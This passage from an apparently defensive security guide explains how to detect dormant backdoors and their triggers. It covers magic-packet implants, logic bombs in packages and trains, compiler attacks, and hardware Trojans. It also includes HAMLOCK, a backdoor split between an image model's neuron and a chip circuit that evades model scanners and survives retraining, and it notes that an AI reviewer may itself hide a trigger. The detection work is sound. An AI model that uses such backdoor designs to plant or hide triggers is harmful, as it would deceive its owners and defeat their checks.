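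Ordinary traffic passes the BPFDoor filter all the time, because port 53 is the port for DNS queries. Together, the two paths accept practically any UDP packet to that port. If passing the filter were enough to open the backdoor, the first DNS query to reach the machine would open it. The secret check must therefore come later, in the program that receives the packets. If F(x) is 1 for a packet that passes the filter and S(x) is 1 for one that passes the secret check, the full trigger is:

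T(x) = F(x) × S(x)

The solver's packet makes F(x) equal to 1 and leaves S(x) at 0. Boesenach suggests sending such packets across a network to find infected machines. This would work only on implants that react visibly to a packet with the wrong secret.

### Three kinds of lock

S(x) can be a plain test on the packet's contents, a test that needs a secret key stored in the program, or a challenge that only the holder of a private key can answer. How much an analyst who has the program can do depends on which of these it uses.

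| Lock | Read a recorded trigger | Set the program off | Take control of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain test | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no other lock follows |
| Key stored in the program | Yes, after extracting the key | Yes | Yes, after learning its commands |
| Private-key challenge | Yes, if the packet itself has only a plain test | Yes, as far as the challenge | No |

A simple test for an activation signal can still be hard to recognise from outside. *Invisible thieves in the front yard* (Hsieh, 2025) describes MagicLocksmith, a backdoor on network equipment at a large Taiwanese cloud provider. It accepts a message of exactly 124 bytes and combines the first 16 bytes with the next 16 using XOR (which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same). The result must equal a constant in the program, and a checksum must also be correct.

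With four bits instead of 128, and 1011 as the constant, the pair 0110 and 1101 would pass. So would 0001 and 1010. The attackers can pick the first half at random each time and calculate the second, so triggers need not share any bytes, and a network filter that looks for fixed bytes will miss them. Someone who knows the constant can do the same calculation on every packet, and random data would pass only once in 2¹²⁸ tries. Hsieh's team recorded several triggers and decrypted the attacker's address in them, because each packet contained the key to its own contents. The later commands remained unreadable because MagicLocksmith protects them with a public key, and only the attackers have the matching private key.

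Password checks are harder to solve than other plain tests. Newer BPFDoor samples store only a hash of the password, and a solver can't reverse a good hash function, so an analyst has to guess passwords, hash each one and compare it with the stored hash. *BPFDoor*, a study by the researcher haxrob of samples from a 2025 telecom breach, explains two mistakes that make guessing easier. The password's first letter can only be m, s or j, because it also selects what the backdoor does. The program also adds the same fixed text to every password before hashing it, so an analyst can test one guess against all the samples at once. haxrob published twelve recovered passwords, mostly English words run together, and withheld others that would have identified the victims.

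SLEEPWALKER's triggers are encrypted with AES-256, whose key has too many possible values (2²⁵⁶) to guess, but Reichel extracted the key from the program file. It has to be there because AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and the implant needs it to read its orders. With the key, a defender can decrypt any triggers recorded from network traffic and could also write valid ones. Reichel still had to work out the command language to understand the decrypted bytes. Defenders can't learn from the file what the attackers planned to do, because each payload arrives with its trigger.

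After a packet matches one of J-magic's five patterns, the infected router contacts an address given in that packet. It generates a random five-character string, encrypts it with a public key stored in the program and sends the result. Only someone with the matching private key can decrypt the string and return it. The router opens a command line if it receives the correct string and otherwise closes the connection. Lumen suspects the developer added this challenge to stop rival hackers from taking over infected routers.

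A five-character string of letters and digits has 62⁵ possible values, or about 916 million, so a blind guess will almost certainly fail. A computer could still encrypt every possible string in advance and look up the answer if the encryption always gave the same result for the same string. Standard RSA software prevents this by adding random padding.

An analyst could still detect J-magic by sending a test packet that gives the analyst's own address, because an infected router sends back a challenge before it checks the private key. This test wouldn't work on the backdoor planted in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. That backdoor was hidden in the program that handles remote logins on some Linux systems. According to *Anatomy of a Backdoor*, only the holder of a particular private key could create the certificate that activated it. A defender without the key could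 therefore read the whole implant and still be unable to activate it. A neural network can also contain a trigger that requires a private key, which limits what testing a model can prove.

### How to look for a silent listener

Many companies look for infections by watching outgoing traffic, since most malware contacts its operator for instructions. A silent listener sends nothing until its trigger arrives, and a port scan doesn't detect it. Slashdot's *Windows Backdoor 'Sleepwalker' Hides in Memory Until Activated by a 'Magic Packet'* quotes Reichel's warning that a machine can be fully compromised "while producing nothing at all for a network monitor to flag".

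Outgoing traffic is still worth watching because not every variant is silent. Rapid7 found a version of BPFDoor that regularly contacts fake time servers and, if the connection fails, tries again after one to two and a half minutes. A silent implant may also become visible in the traffic once it is activated. SLEEPWALKER can avoid this on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server, by exchanging data with the host through VMware's internal channel, which an ordinary network recording doesn't capture.

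The most direct check on Linux is to run `ss -0pb` as an administrator, which lists the programs that receive copies of packets, along with their filters. The list will also include legitimate programs, such as the operating system's network services, so the auditor has to trace each entry to a known program. Older advice was to search for programs with a "raw" socket, the type that BPFDoor used to open. haxrob found that newer samples open a different type, which receives the same traffic but doesn't appear in that search.

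The auditor should find the file behind each running program and compare its hash with the vendor's, because a program's name isn't enough to identify it. BPFDoor samples have posed as a disk monitor, as the container software Docker and as the hardware-monitoring agent on HPE servers. One variant shuts down the real HPE agent and takes its place. Rapid7 also advises looking for running programs whose file no longer exists on the disk, but this check misses the newest samples, which leave their file there.

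The equivalent on Windows is to list each program's loaded libraries with their full paths. A dpapi.dll in the same folder as ERAAgent.exe is a strong sign of SLEEPWALKER, because the real one belongs in the Windows system folder. PolySwarm also describes two changes that SLEEPWALKER can make to Windows security settings to allow connections without a login. Those settings also appear on some clean machines, so they are only supporting evidence. Reichel published a scanner for these signs.

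All these lists come from the operating system, and an implant in the kernel can remove itself from them. Inspecting memory avoids part of this problem. The auditor copies memory while the machine is running, then searches the copy on a clean computer for filters, hidden programs and known fragments of malware. The auditor has to make the copy before any restart. On a virtual machine, the host can make it without help from the suspect system. Searches for known fragments also go out of date. When haxrob tried a set of detection rules from 2022 on newer BPFDoor samples, the rules missed quite a few.

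Recording incoming traffic can capture the trigger, as it did for Hsieh's team, but only if the attacker sends it during the recording and the defender knows what to look for. Lumen had a sample of J-magic, so it could search traffic records from mid-March to 1 September 2024 for the malware's five trigger patterns. Less than 0.01% of the traffic matched. After Lumen discarded destinations that weren't Juniper routers, 36 addresses remained, and only ten of them had received more than one matching packet.

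Lumen warns that the single matches are more likely to be false positives. One pattern requires little more than a particular source port and destination port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A computer picks a source port for each new connection, on Linux normally from a range of about 28,000, so roughly one in 28,000 ordinary connections to port 443 would match by chance. An infected router would presumably respond to such a match by trying to contact a meaningless address, so unexplained connection attempts from a router are worth investigating.

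The hospital can list the packet filters on its AI server in a few minutes. It should repeat the check after updates and on the other machines that can reach the server, since any of them could relay a trigger.

A phone or a battery-powered sensor needs a radio check as well. The auditor switches the device off, puts it in a room with metal walls that keep out other transmissions, and records any signals with an antenna and a spectrum analyser. For the iPhones that Classen and colleagues studied, the recording should last longer than 24 hours, because Find My signals are normal on the first day but Bluetooth signals after that need an explanation. The phone should be off its charger from the start, because some of the test phones switched themselves back on a couple of hours after being unplugged, which an auditor could mistake for the work of an implant.

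A device that transmits nothing while being recorded in the shielded room may still have a wake-up receiver, because the receiver can listen without transmitting and the walls block the signal that would activate it. A shielding bag is a weaker barrier, because small gaps let a lot of signal through. Leaving a phone outside the building is a safer way to ensure that it can't respond during a meeting.

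## How to find hidden conditions in program code

A running program can activate a payload without an outside signal by testing a value that the machine already has, such as the date. In *TriggerScope*, Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues describe an Android app that checked the date and, on 21 May 2011, sent spam to every contact on the phone. Other programs test the device's location, the name of the logged-in user or a count, as in the trains that stopped at one million kilometres.

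The trigger can also be something that fails to happen. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. If t is the current time, s is the last time the program detected the expected event, and L is the longest wait it allows, then:

T(x) = 1 when t − s > L

A simpler kind of trigger checks whether something still exists. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, wrote code that checked whether Lu's account in the company directory was still active. When the company dismissed Lu on 9 September 2019, the code locked out thousands of users. A US court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in 2025. Normal testing can't find such a trigger, because the expected account or event is always present. The auditor has to remove what the code might be checking for on an isolated copy of the system, for example by disabling an account, cutting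 the network or letting a licence lapse.

### A four-line example

This harmless program has a date trigger:

```
today = current_date()
if today >= date(2027, 3, 1):
    print("Hello from the hidden branch")
print("Report saved")
```

Until the end of February 2027 it prints only "Report saved". From 1 March it prints the greeting first.

| Method | Result on the example | What can defeat the method |
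|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Line 2 is in plain view | Thousands of other lines, or a disguised date |
| Static analysis | Flags line 2, if printing text counts as a sensitive action | A condition that looks like normal behaviour |
| Symbolic execution | Calculates a date that leads to line 3 | Too many paths through the program |
| Moving the clock forward | Prints the greeting | A short window of dates, or time from another source |
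| Fuzzing | Nothing, because the program's only input is the clock | An exact value that random inputs almost never match |
| Comparing with a rebuilt copy | Nothing, if the published source has all four lines | A trigger in the source, or a compromised compiler |

An auditor can review code faster by searching for calls that fetch the date, the location or the user's name, and for variables that count events. The auditor then traces each value to the conditions that use it and checks what those conditions control. This is practical for a short script, but a modern application includes libraries written by hundreds of outside developers, and few owners read that code.

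### Packages set to fail in 2027 and 2028

Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, describes nine packages with trigger dates that are still in the future. Someone using the name shanhai666 published them in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, the main public library of add-on code for Microsoft's .NET platform. After a package's trigger date, every database query has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole application.

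*Nine NuGet packages disrupt DBs and industrial systems with time-delayed payloads* (Paganini, 2025) gives trigger dates in August 2027 and November 2028. One package, Sharp7Extend, targets industrial controllers, and its malicious code runs straight after installation instead of on those dates, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. The packages are no longer on NuGet, but people had downloaded them 9,488 times, and taking them down doesn't remove copies already inside other programs.

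A reader of the source could easily have missed the trigger. Each package does the job it advertises, and eSecurity Planet's *Malicious NuGet Packages Hide Time-Delayed Sabotage Code* puts the malicious part at about 20 lines. Some of the dates are encrypted, so a search for "2027" would not find them. An ordinary-looking command for sending a query runs the malicious lines, so a programmer who uses the package calls them without knowing it.

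The 20% chance also makes testing harder. Even with the clock set past the trigger date, a single query has an 80% chance of working normally. An auditor needs 21 queries for a 99% chance of seeing at least one shutdown, because 0.8²¹ is about 0.009. In daily use, the shutdowns would look like ordinary server failures.

### Searching for rare conditions automatically

Static analysis examines code without running it. Most static analysis tools look for suspicious actions, but a payload may use only actions that the program needs anyway. Fratantonio and colleagues give the example of a navigation app for soldiers that shows a longer route after a certain date. The app reads the location and contacts a server, as any navigation app does. Their tool, TriggerScope, therefore looks mainly at the condition that triggers an action.

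It first traces where each value in the app comes from, so that it can recognise the current time, the phone's location or the text of an incoming message even after several calculations. Next, it works out which conditions must be true for each piece of code to run, and simplifies them. If some code runs when p and q are both true, and also when p is false and q is true, then p makes no difference:

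(p and q) or (not p and q) = q

The tool then keeps conditions that are true only in narrow circumstances, such as a comparison between the clock and a fixed date. Finally, it checks whether the condition controls a sensitive action, such as opening a network connection. The control can be indirect, as when the guarded code only changes a variable that a later condition tests.

Fratantonio and colleagues ran TriggerScope on apps from the Google Play store that they presumed to be benign. Of the 9,313 apps it finished analyzing, 1,386 had a condition on time, place or text messages. The test for narrowness cut this to 462, the test for sensitive actions to 117, and final filters to 35. The team counted all 35 as false positives, a rate of 0.38%, but two were real discoveries. One app unlocked the phone for anyone who texted it a long string fixed in its code. The other replied with the phone's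 location to any text containing two keywords.

TriggerScope also found the trigger in all 14 malicious apps in the test, including 11 that a hired team had written to be as stealthy as possible. The sample is small, though, and a tool that missed one logic bomb in five would still catch all 14 about 4% of the time.

Samhi and Bartel (2021) tried without success to reproduce these results in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. They could not obtain TriggerScope, so they wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. They ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analysing about 406,000 and flagged 99,651. Even if every flagged app that any antivirus engine had ever reported is counted as a correct detection, false alarms made up 17% of the apps analysed. On a smaller set chosen by the original study's criteria, TSOpen flagged 3,099 apps,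 while TriggerScope had flagged 35.

Samhi and Bartel tested possible explanations for the gap. The time limit and the age of the apps had little effect, but the list of sensitive actions had a large one. Their list had 12,755 entries, and one of them, displaying text on the screen, accounted for an eighth of the suspicious triggers in one test. They had to remove more than 90% of the list at random to bring the false positive rate down to about 0.3%, and TSOpen then missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps. Examining only the code in the app's own package also brought the rate down to 0.3%, but in some apps this left out more than 93% of the code.

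The comparison isn't conclusive, because the original list of benign apps no longer exists and the new tool may differ from the old one in unnoticed ways. Still, an owner should plan for the higher false alarm rate. Among 1,000 clean programs, a rate of 0.38% would produce about four false alarms, while 17% would produce 170.

Legitimate programs contain many of the same conditions as malicious ones, such as a countdown to an event. One flagged app helped students cheat in exams by vibrating when a certain text arrived, which is dishonest but doesn't harm the phone's owner. The code doesn't show whether the owner agreed to such a condition.

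Later tools check whether a condition fits the app's purpose. In *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues group similar apps and look for conditions that are unusual in each group. A condition based on nearby phone masts is normal in a navigation app but unusual in a bubble-shooting game, where their tool found a real logic bomb. Grouping raised the share of flagged operations that were logic bombs from 29.7% to 58.8%. Attackers can respond by choosing triggers that suit the app. In *Beyond Conventional Triggers*, Wang, Luo and Li report that triggers built around an app's normal use of its sensors consistently evaded current detection methods.

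Static analysis can also fail to identify which code runs. An Android app can schedule a task that the system starts only while the battery is charging, so the app never calls that task directly. Bissyandé and Klein (2026) warn that such arrangements can disguise logic bombs. Whether a task runs can also depend on a remote server, whose code the auditor doesn't have.

These tools are better at showing a human reviewer where to look than at deciding whether code is malicious. When Samhi and Bartel checked 200 apps by hand, TSOpen's output led them to any malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

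### Calculating the input that opens a branch

Symbolic execution, which both Android tools use in part, treats an input as an unknown and follows every path the program could take. In the four-line example, the date becomes an unknown d, and the program has one path for d before 1 March 2027 and another for d from that date on. A solver, the same kind of program that can construct a packet to pass a filter, then finds a date that leads to each path. The auditor can run the program with each date and watch what it does.

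MineSweeper, a research tool from 2008, looked for hidden conditions in programs without source code. According to Samhi and Bartel, it found the trigger-based behaviour in four real programs in under 30 minutes each, with fewer than 14 candidates per program for a person to check.

The main obstacle is the number of paths. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions in a row give 2³⁰ paths, or more than a billion. With a limit of one hour per app, TSOpen failed on a fifth of its apps, and its running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of data objects in an app. An attacker could add useless objects until the analysis runs out of time. Comparing the hash of an input with a stored hash also stops the solver, as happens with the passwords in BPFDoor.

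### Running the program under other conditions

The simplest way to test for a date trigger is to copy the program to an isolated machine, move the clock forward and use the program normally. One big jump can miss a trigger that is active only on certain dates. A jump to February 2023, for example, would have missed the lock in the Polish train, which was active only in the last days of November and December. Testing every day over ten years takes about 3,650 runs, or two and a half days at a minute per run.

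Some harmless programs will also fail on a future date because a licence or security certificate has expired, so the auditor has to rule out those causes. Changing the date misses programs that get the time from a server, and may also miss timers that count how long the machine has been on. Fratantonio and colleagues describe an alternative by Crandall and colleagues, who ran a virtual machine's clock at different speeds and measured how the rate of writing to memory changed. This exposed timed behaviour in four Windows worms.

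Fuzzing runs a program thousands of times with random or slightly altered inputs. It's good at finding crashes, but bad at finding triggers that need an exact value. Most modern fuzzers improve their odds by keeping any input that reaches new code. If a program checks a seven-character password one character at a time, each correct character reaches new code, and a fuzzer needs at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 systematic tries. If the program compares all seven at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, so the fuzzer has to guess the whole password at random. Some fuzzers get around this by copying the values that the program uses in its comparisons into their next inputs, but this doesn't work if the program stores only a hash of the password.

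A fuzzer also needs a rule for recognising a payload. A crash is obvious, but a slightly longer route isn't.

The most useful test result may be the list of code that never ran. Standard tools record which lines a test runs. In the example, no test in 2026 would run line 3, so an auditor could go straight to it. In real programs these lists are long, since most code for handling rare errors also never runs, but an unexecuted branch that opens a network connection or deletes a file is worth checking.

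### Finding the train locks without source code

Redford, q3k and MrTick examined the Newag trains without the source code. In their conference talk, *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, they explain that the workshop SPS found them by searching the web for "Polish hackers". SPS had bought two spare control computers and had the service documents. The team unlocked the first train in August 2022.

Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right to Repair Nightmare* describes how the hackers found the locks by comparing the code of working trains with the code of locked ones. An auditor can do the same with any product that exists in several copies. The comparison fails if every copy contains the same implant and none has activated.

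In its position paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag supports its denial by arguing that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up about 5% of its business, and that SPS could not start the trains because SPS lacked the necessary software and licence. Newag also blames tampering by the researchers for possible "anomalies" in the control system.

The tampering argument can't explain the first failures. According to Newag's own chronology, the railway and SPS asked for help starting trains in April 2022, months before the researchers unlocked one. Newag also states in its copyright suit that the researchers installed no modified software. A missing licence might explain why a workshop couldn't start a train, but not the workshop coordinates that the researchers reported finding in the code. The researchers told 404 Media, in *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair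 DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*, that they were "100% certain" of their findings. No court had settled who was right when Spider's Web reported on the cases in March 2026.

The Warsaw suit, for more than 6.4 million złoty, concerns copyright and unfair competition. The Gdańsk suit, for more than 5.1 million, mainly concerns damage to Newag's reputation. In 2024 SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains, according to Krechetov and Savenkova in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* says that the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau has been auditing a contract for 17 other Newag trains since March 2024, including the technical solutions Newag used in them.

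As part of the dispute, Newag argues that only a lawful holder of the software may reverse-engineer it, and that the railway never bought a licence. The hospital can avoid that argument by including a right to inspect the software in its purchase contract.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

Reading the source code proves little if the installed program was built from different code. The XZ Utils backdoor depended on a build script that was in the published download but missing from the project's public version history, where most reviewers would have looked.

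A reproducible build lets outsiders check that a program was built from its published source. The developer arranges the build so that the same source, compiler and settings always produce exactly the same file. An outsider can then build the program independently and compare hashes. Ordinary builds usually fail this test for innocent reasons, because the compiler may insert the time, a folder name or a list of files in arbitrary order. Developers have to make these details consistent or remove them first. A match shows that the program came from that source. Somebody still has to read the source, because any trigger in it will be in both copies.

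The compiler can also be the source of the trouble. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is the program that turns source code into a program the machine can run, and it is usually written in the language that it compiles. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden triggers:

1. When it compiles the login program, it adds a password that always works.
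2. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source, it adds both triggers to the new compiler.

The attacker needs the malicious source only to build the first compromised compiler, and then restores the clean source. People who read the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but rebuilding the compiler with the existing one puts the triggers back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A reproducible build doesn't help if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because all the copies will match.

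David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a practical reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. It needs a second compiler from an independent source. Let S be the source of the suspect compiler C, and let C(S) be the program that C produces from S. If C is honest and its builds are reproducible, then compiling its own source gives C again:

C(S) = C

The auditor compiles S with the independent compiler D, which gives a new compiler P = D(S). P consists of different bytes from C, because D translates code in its own way, but P should do exactly what S describes. The auditor then uses P to compile S once more:

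Q = P(S)

If C corresponds to its source, Q and C are identical, byte for byte. If C contains Thompson's triggers, Q will differ from C because D never added the triggers to P. Wheeler used the method on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and showed that it detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

The second compiler, D, can have flaws as long as it lacks a trigger that recognises the source code S and adds the same payload. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers in a coordinated way, and the auditor can make that harder by repeating the test with a third. The method doesn't reveal malicious code in S, and it assumes that the machine running the test reports the bytes correctly.

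### AI models as reviewers

AI models can read far more code than a person can, including compiled programs, and they have found flaws that people missed for years, including the one in EDK II. The best evidence on hidden backdoors is BinaryAudit, a 2026 benchmark that the software company Quesma built with Redford, one of the people who examined the trains. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists 33 tasks and 26 models. The testers hid backdoors in compiled programs of about 40 megabytes and gave the models standard tools for taking programs apart, but no source code.

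Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 49% of the backdoors, while Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%. Quesma calls the backdoors "relatively obvious" and says most models had a high false positive rate. The false positive rate depends heavily on the program. In Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative*, a test on a clean program that distributes web traffic, 14 of the 15 models listed never reported a backdoor, and Grok 4 correctly reported none in two-thirds of its attempts. Opus 4.6 took 45 minutes and cost $3.31 per attempt on that program, while several other models gave the same correct answer for about ten cents.

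Stronger models have come out since then, so 49% probably understates what current models can do. The figure is still a reason not to treat a model's "no backdoor found" as proof that the code is safe. The reviewing model may also have a hidden trigger.

False positives take less effort to rule out if the auditor asks the model for testable claims. Each claim should include the exact place in the code, the condition and the expected effect. The auditor then sets up that condition on an isolated copy and checks whether the effect occurs. A sensible start for the hospital is to have a model review the agent software and its add-on packages this way, then run that software with the clock stepped through the next few years.

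## How to find hidden triggers and remote off switches in chips

Every check on program code assumes that the chip works as documented. A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, breaks that assumption. The only way to remove one is to replace the chip.

### Triggers made of circuitry

A chip consists of cells, small standard circuits that each perform one operation on signals of 0 or 1. A Trojan's trigger is usually a few extra cells connected to existing wires, and its output stays at 0 until the condition holds. The payload changes a signal elsewhere in the chip. In *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Jain, Zhou and Guin show a payload that is a single OR gate, a cell that outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1. Its inputs are the original signal and the trigger, so the original signal passes through unchanged while the trigger is 0. Once the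 trigger is 1, the gate outputs 1 regardless of the original signal.

The simplest trigger is a gate that reacts to a coincidence. It reads several signals and outputs 1 only when all of them are 1. With four signals:

T(x) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

An attacker picks signals that are rarely 1, so that ordinary use and factory tests almost never produce all four at once.

A counter adds a delay. In one version, the counter goes up by one each time the coincidence occurs, and the payload starts when the counter is full. In another, a single coincidence starts the counter, which then goes up with every tick of the chip's clock. On a chip with a billion ticks per second, a 56-bit counter takes 2⁵⁶ / 10⁹ seconds to fill, or about 2.3 years. An ordinary counter loses its value when the power goes off, so unplugging the server restarts the wait unless the attacker has found a way to store the count permanently.

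The third type uses no counter. In a design called A2, by Yang and colleagues, a capacitor gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches between 0 and 1, and the charge slowly leaks away. Suppose each switch adds one unit and the trigger needs more than five. If the wire switches so seldom that half the charge leaks away between switches, the total never exceeds two units. If it switches fast enough that only a tenth leaks away, the total passes five on the seventh switch. An attacker's program could produce the rapid switching by repeating one unusual instruction. Normal programs might use the same instruction occasionally without setting off the trigger.

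### Where in production an attacker could add one

According to Jain and colleagues, an attacker could modify a chip at any stage up to assembly and packaging. The stage determines whether a clean version exists for an auditor to compare the chip with.

| Stage | What an attacker could do there | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made blocks from outside suppliers | Hide a Trojan inside a block that the designer buys | None, only the block's specification |
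| The designer's own team and software tools | Add cells before the layout is final | Earlier versions of the design |
| The factory | Add, replace or rewire cells | The layout that the designer sent |
| Packaging and transport | Swap the chip for an altered one | The layout, or chips from another shipment |

Most AI chip companies design their chips and pay another company to manufacture them. The factory often runs the production tests too, so an attacker there can look up the test inputs and choose a trigger that none of them sets off.

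### What each detection method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs | Does the chip survive? | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic tests | The design, to calculate inputs and correct outputs | Yes | Long counters, analog triggers and most large coincidences |
| Power and timing measurements | A clean chip or an accurate simulation | Yes | Trojans smaller than the normal variation between chips |
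| Design review | The full circuit description | No chip needed | Anything the factory added |
| Laser probing | A test mode and access to the back of the chip | Yes | Triggers without memory cells |
| Electron microscope images | A trustworthy layout and a chip to sacrifice | No | Trojans already in the layout |

Logic tests apply chosen inputs and compare the outputs with those expected from the design. They are difficult because there are so many possible triggers. If a chip has 1,000 rarely active wires, an attacker can choose four of them for a trigger in about 41 billion ways, and real chips have far more wires. Researchers have looked for test sets that cover many triggers at once. Jain and colleagues describe one that targets only triggers with a single condition but also sets off many with several conditions. It did better than random inputs on a set of small standard circuits.

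Extra circuitry draws some current and slightly slows the wires it reads, so power and timing measurements can reveal a Trojan that has never activated. But Trojan-free chips from the same factory also differ from one another. A Trojan of 100 cells in a chip of a million adds only 0.01% to the cell count, so these normal differences hide its effect. Testers can make the effect easier to detect by activating one part of the chip at a time. In a part with 10,000 cells, the same Trojan adds 1%.

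Design review happens before manufacture and resembles static analysis of program code. FANCI, a tool published in 2013, calculates how often each wire can affect the result it feeds into and flags wires that almost never affect it. An attacker can try to evade this check by spreading the trigger condition over several clock cycles so that no single wire looks unusual.

Laser probing works because infrared light passes through silicon. Stern and colleagues shone a laser through the back of a running chip and mapped its flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit. They then switched the chip to its factory test mode, which links all the legitimate flip-flops into a chain, and sent alternating ones and zeros through it. A flip-flop that appeared on the first map but did not follow the pattern was not part of the original design. The method needs no clean chip for comparison. It finds triggers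 that use counters, but not those that use only a simple coincidence gate or a capacitor, because these have no flip-flops.

### Four chips under an electron microscope

The best public evidence on imaging comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They used four real chips from the manufacturing generations known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (smaller numbers mean smaller circuits). To emulate Trojans, the red team created ten differences between each chip and its design file (four added cells and six replaced ones), which the blue team had to find. Together, the 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the cells.

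The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, first by milling and then with a chemical, to expose the lowest layer of circuitry. They photographed that layer in small tiles with an electron microscope, then used software to join the tiles and align them with the design file. To find added cells, they checked areas that the design had left as filler for the small vertical connections that working cells have and filler lacks. To find replaced cells, they compared each cell with a reference picture of the type specified in the design file.

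| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False positives for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
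| Computer time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. They also wrongly flagged 517 of 3.4 million cells, 161 of them because of dust or debris. On the 28 nm chip, only 7 of the 367 flagged cells were real changes, but a person can look through 367 pictures in a day.

The three misses matter less if a Trojan needs several cells. If the method misses half of all replaced cells at random, it would miss all five cells of a five-cell Trojan about 3% of the time. But the misses may not be random, because the software could repeatedly confuse cells that look alike. Puschner and colleagues attribute the misses to image quality and expect better microscopes and algorithms to help.

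The study assumes that tampering happens only at the factory or in transport. A Trojan added during design would be in the layout too, so the picture of the chip would still match. The team also examined only the lowest layer, so a change confined to the wiring above it would not show up. A change in the silicon's chemical impurities probably would not show up either, because it alters how a cell behaves but not its outline.

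Checking an AI chip this way would take much more work. The team imaged just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip in 36 hours. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, measures 814 square millimetres and has smaller circuits. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image it. The owner would also have to obtain the layout, which chip companies treat as a trade secret, and destroy the chip. The result would apply directly only to that chip, since an attacker might alter only part of a shipment.

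### Leaving no room for a Trojan

Designers can also try to make a chip hard to alter by giving it a dense, carefully arranged layout. This leaves less of what an attacker at the factory needs: space for extra cells, routes for their wires, and enough slack in the circuit's timing that the changes don't slow it noticeably.

Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, tested how well chip layouts can be defended against Trojans. Four competing blue teams, with 23 chip designers between them, strengthened layouts for a 7 nm process, while a red team of three experts kept trying new Trojans and new ways to insert them. The defences had to meet normal manufacturing requirements, with no timing or design-rule errors, and neither side could rely on filler or spare cells for an easy advantage. Even the most optimised layouts had some exploitable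 weaknesses.

The contest measured whether a Trojan would fit in a chip's layout. Nobody manufactured the chips, so it didn't test whether a microscope would find the Trojan afterwards. Its result still means that an auditor needs to inspect a chip even if the designer hardened its layout.

### A backdoor split between a model and a chip

Checking the chip and the AI model separately can miss a backdoor that needs both to work. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such a backdoor for models that classify images. Its trigger is a three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of a picture.

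The altered model contains half of the trigger. A neuron, the basic unit of these models, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker changes one neuron so that it responds only to the area where the square would be. If a(x) is the neuron's output for picture x and τ is a threshold, then:

T(x) = 1 when a(x) > τ

The model does not use this signal and still classifies the picture correctly. The other half is a circuit in the chip that reads one to eight bits of the neuron's output. When the value is high enough, a payload circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others. A second version uses three neurons in different layers and activates only if all three outputs are high.

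On a clean chip, the altered models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of pictures with the square. On a chip with the Trojan, they gave it for 100% of those pictures with the one-neuron version and 93% to 100% with the three-neuron version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, and usually by much less. The experiments covered four collections of pictures, including handwritten digits and road signs.

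Scanning the model alone finds nothing because most scanners look for a small pattern that changes the model's answer, and here no pattern does. Amgain and colleagues tried two detectors that examine how a model processes each picture. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored 0.89 or more against a conventional backdoor, which lies wholly in the weights, but about 0.5 against HAMLOCK. Two other scanners flagged none of the HAMLOCK models, but they also missed the conventional backdoor, so their failure is little evidence that the split design evades detection.

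Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either. The one-neuron version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version at least 89.5% of the time. Even retraining on pictures with the square didn't help, because the model already classified them correctly, so there were no errors to correct.

The evidence that the circuit is hard to find is weaker. Amgain and colleagues call it undetectable, but they designed it with standard software for a 45 nm process and never manufactured it. They argued that logic tests and power measurements would miss it, but ran neither. The circuit takes up at most 0.1% of the chip's area. It used 0.05% or less of the power on two of the three designs, but 3.4% on a very small, low-power one, where a measurement might reveal it. Imaging the chip under a microscope is more promising, and would have a good chance of finding the circuit if the factory added it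 and the owner had a trustworthy layout. Puschner and colleagues found all 16 of their added cells, and this Trojan also needs extra cells.

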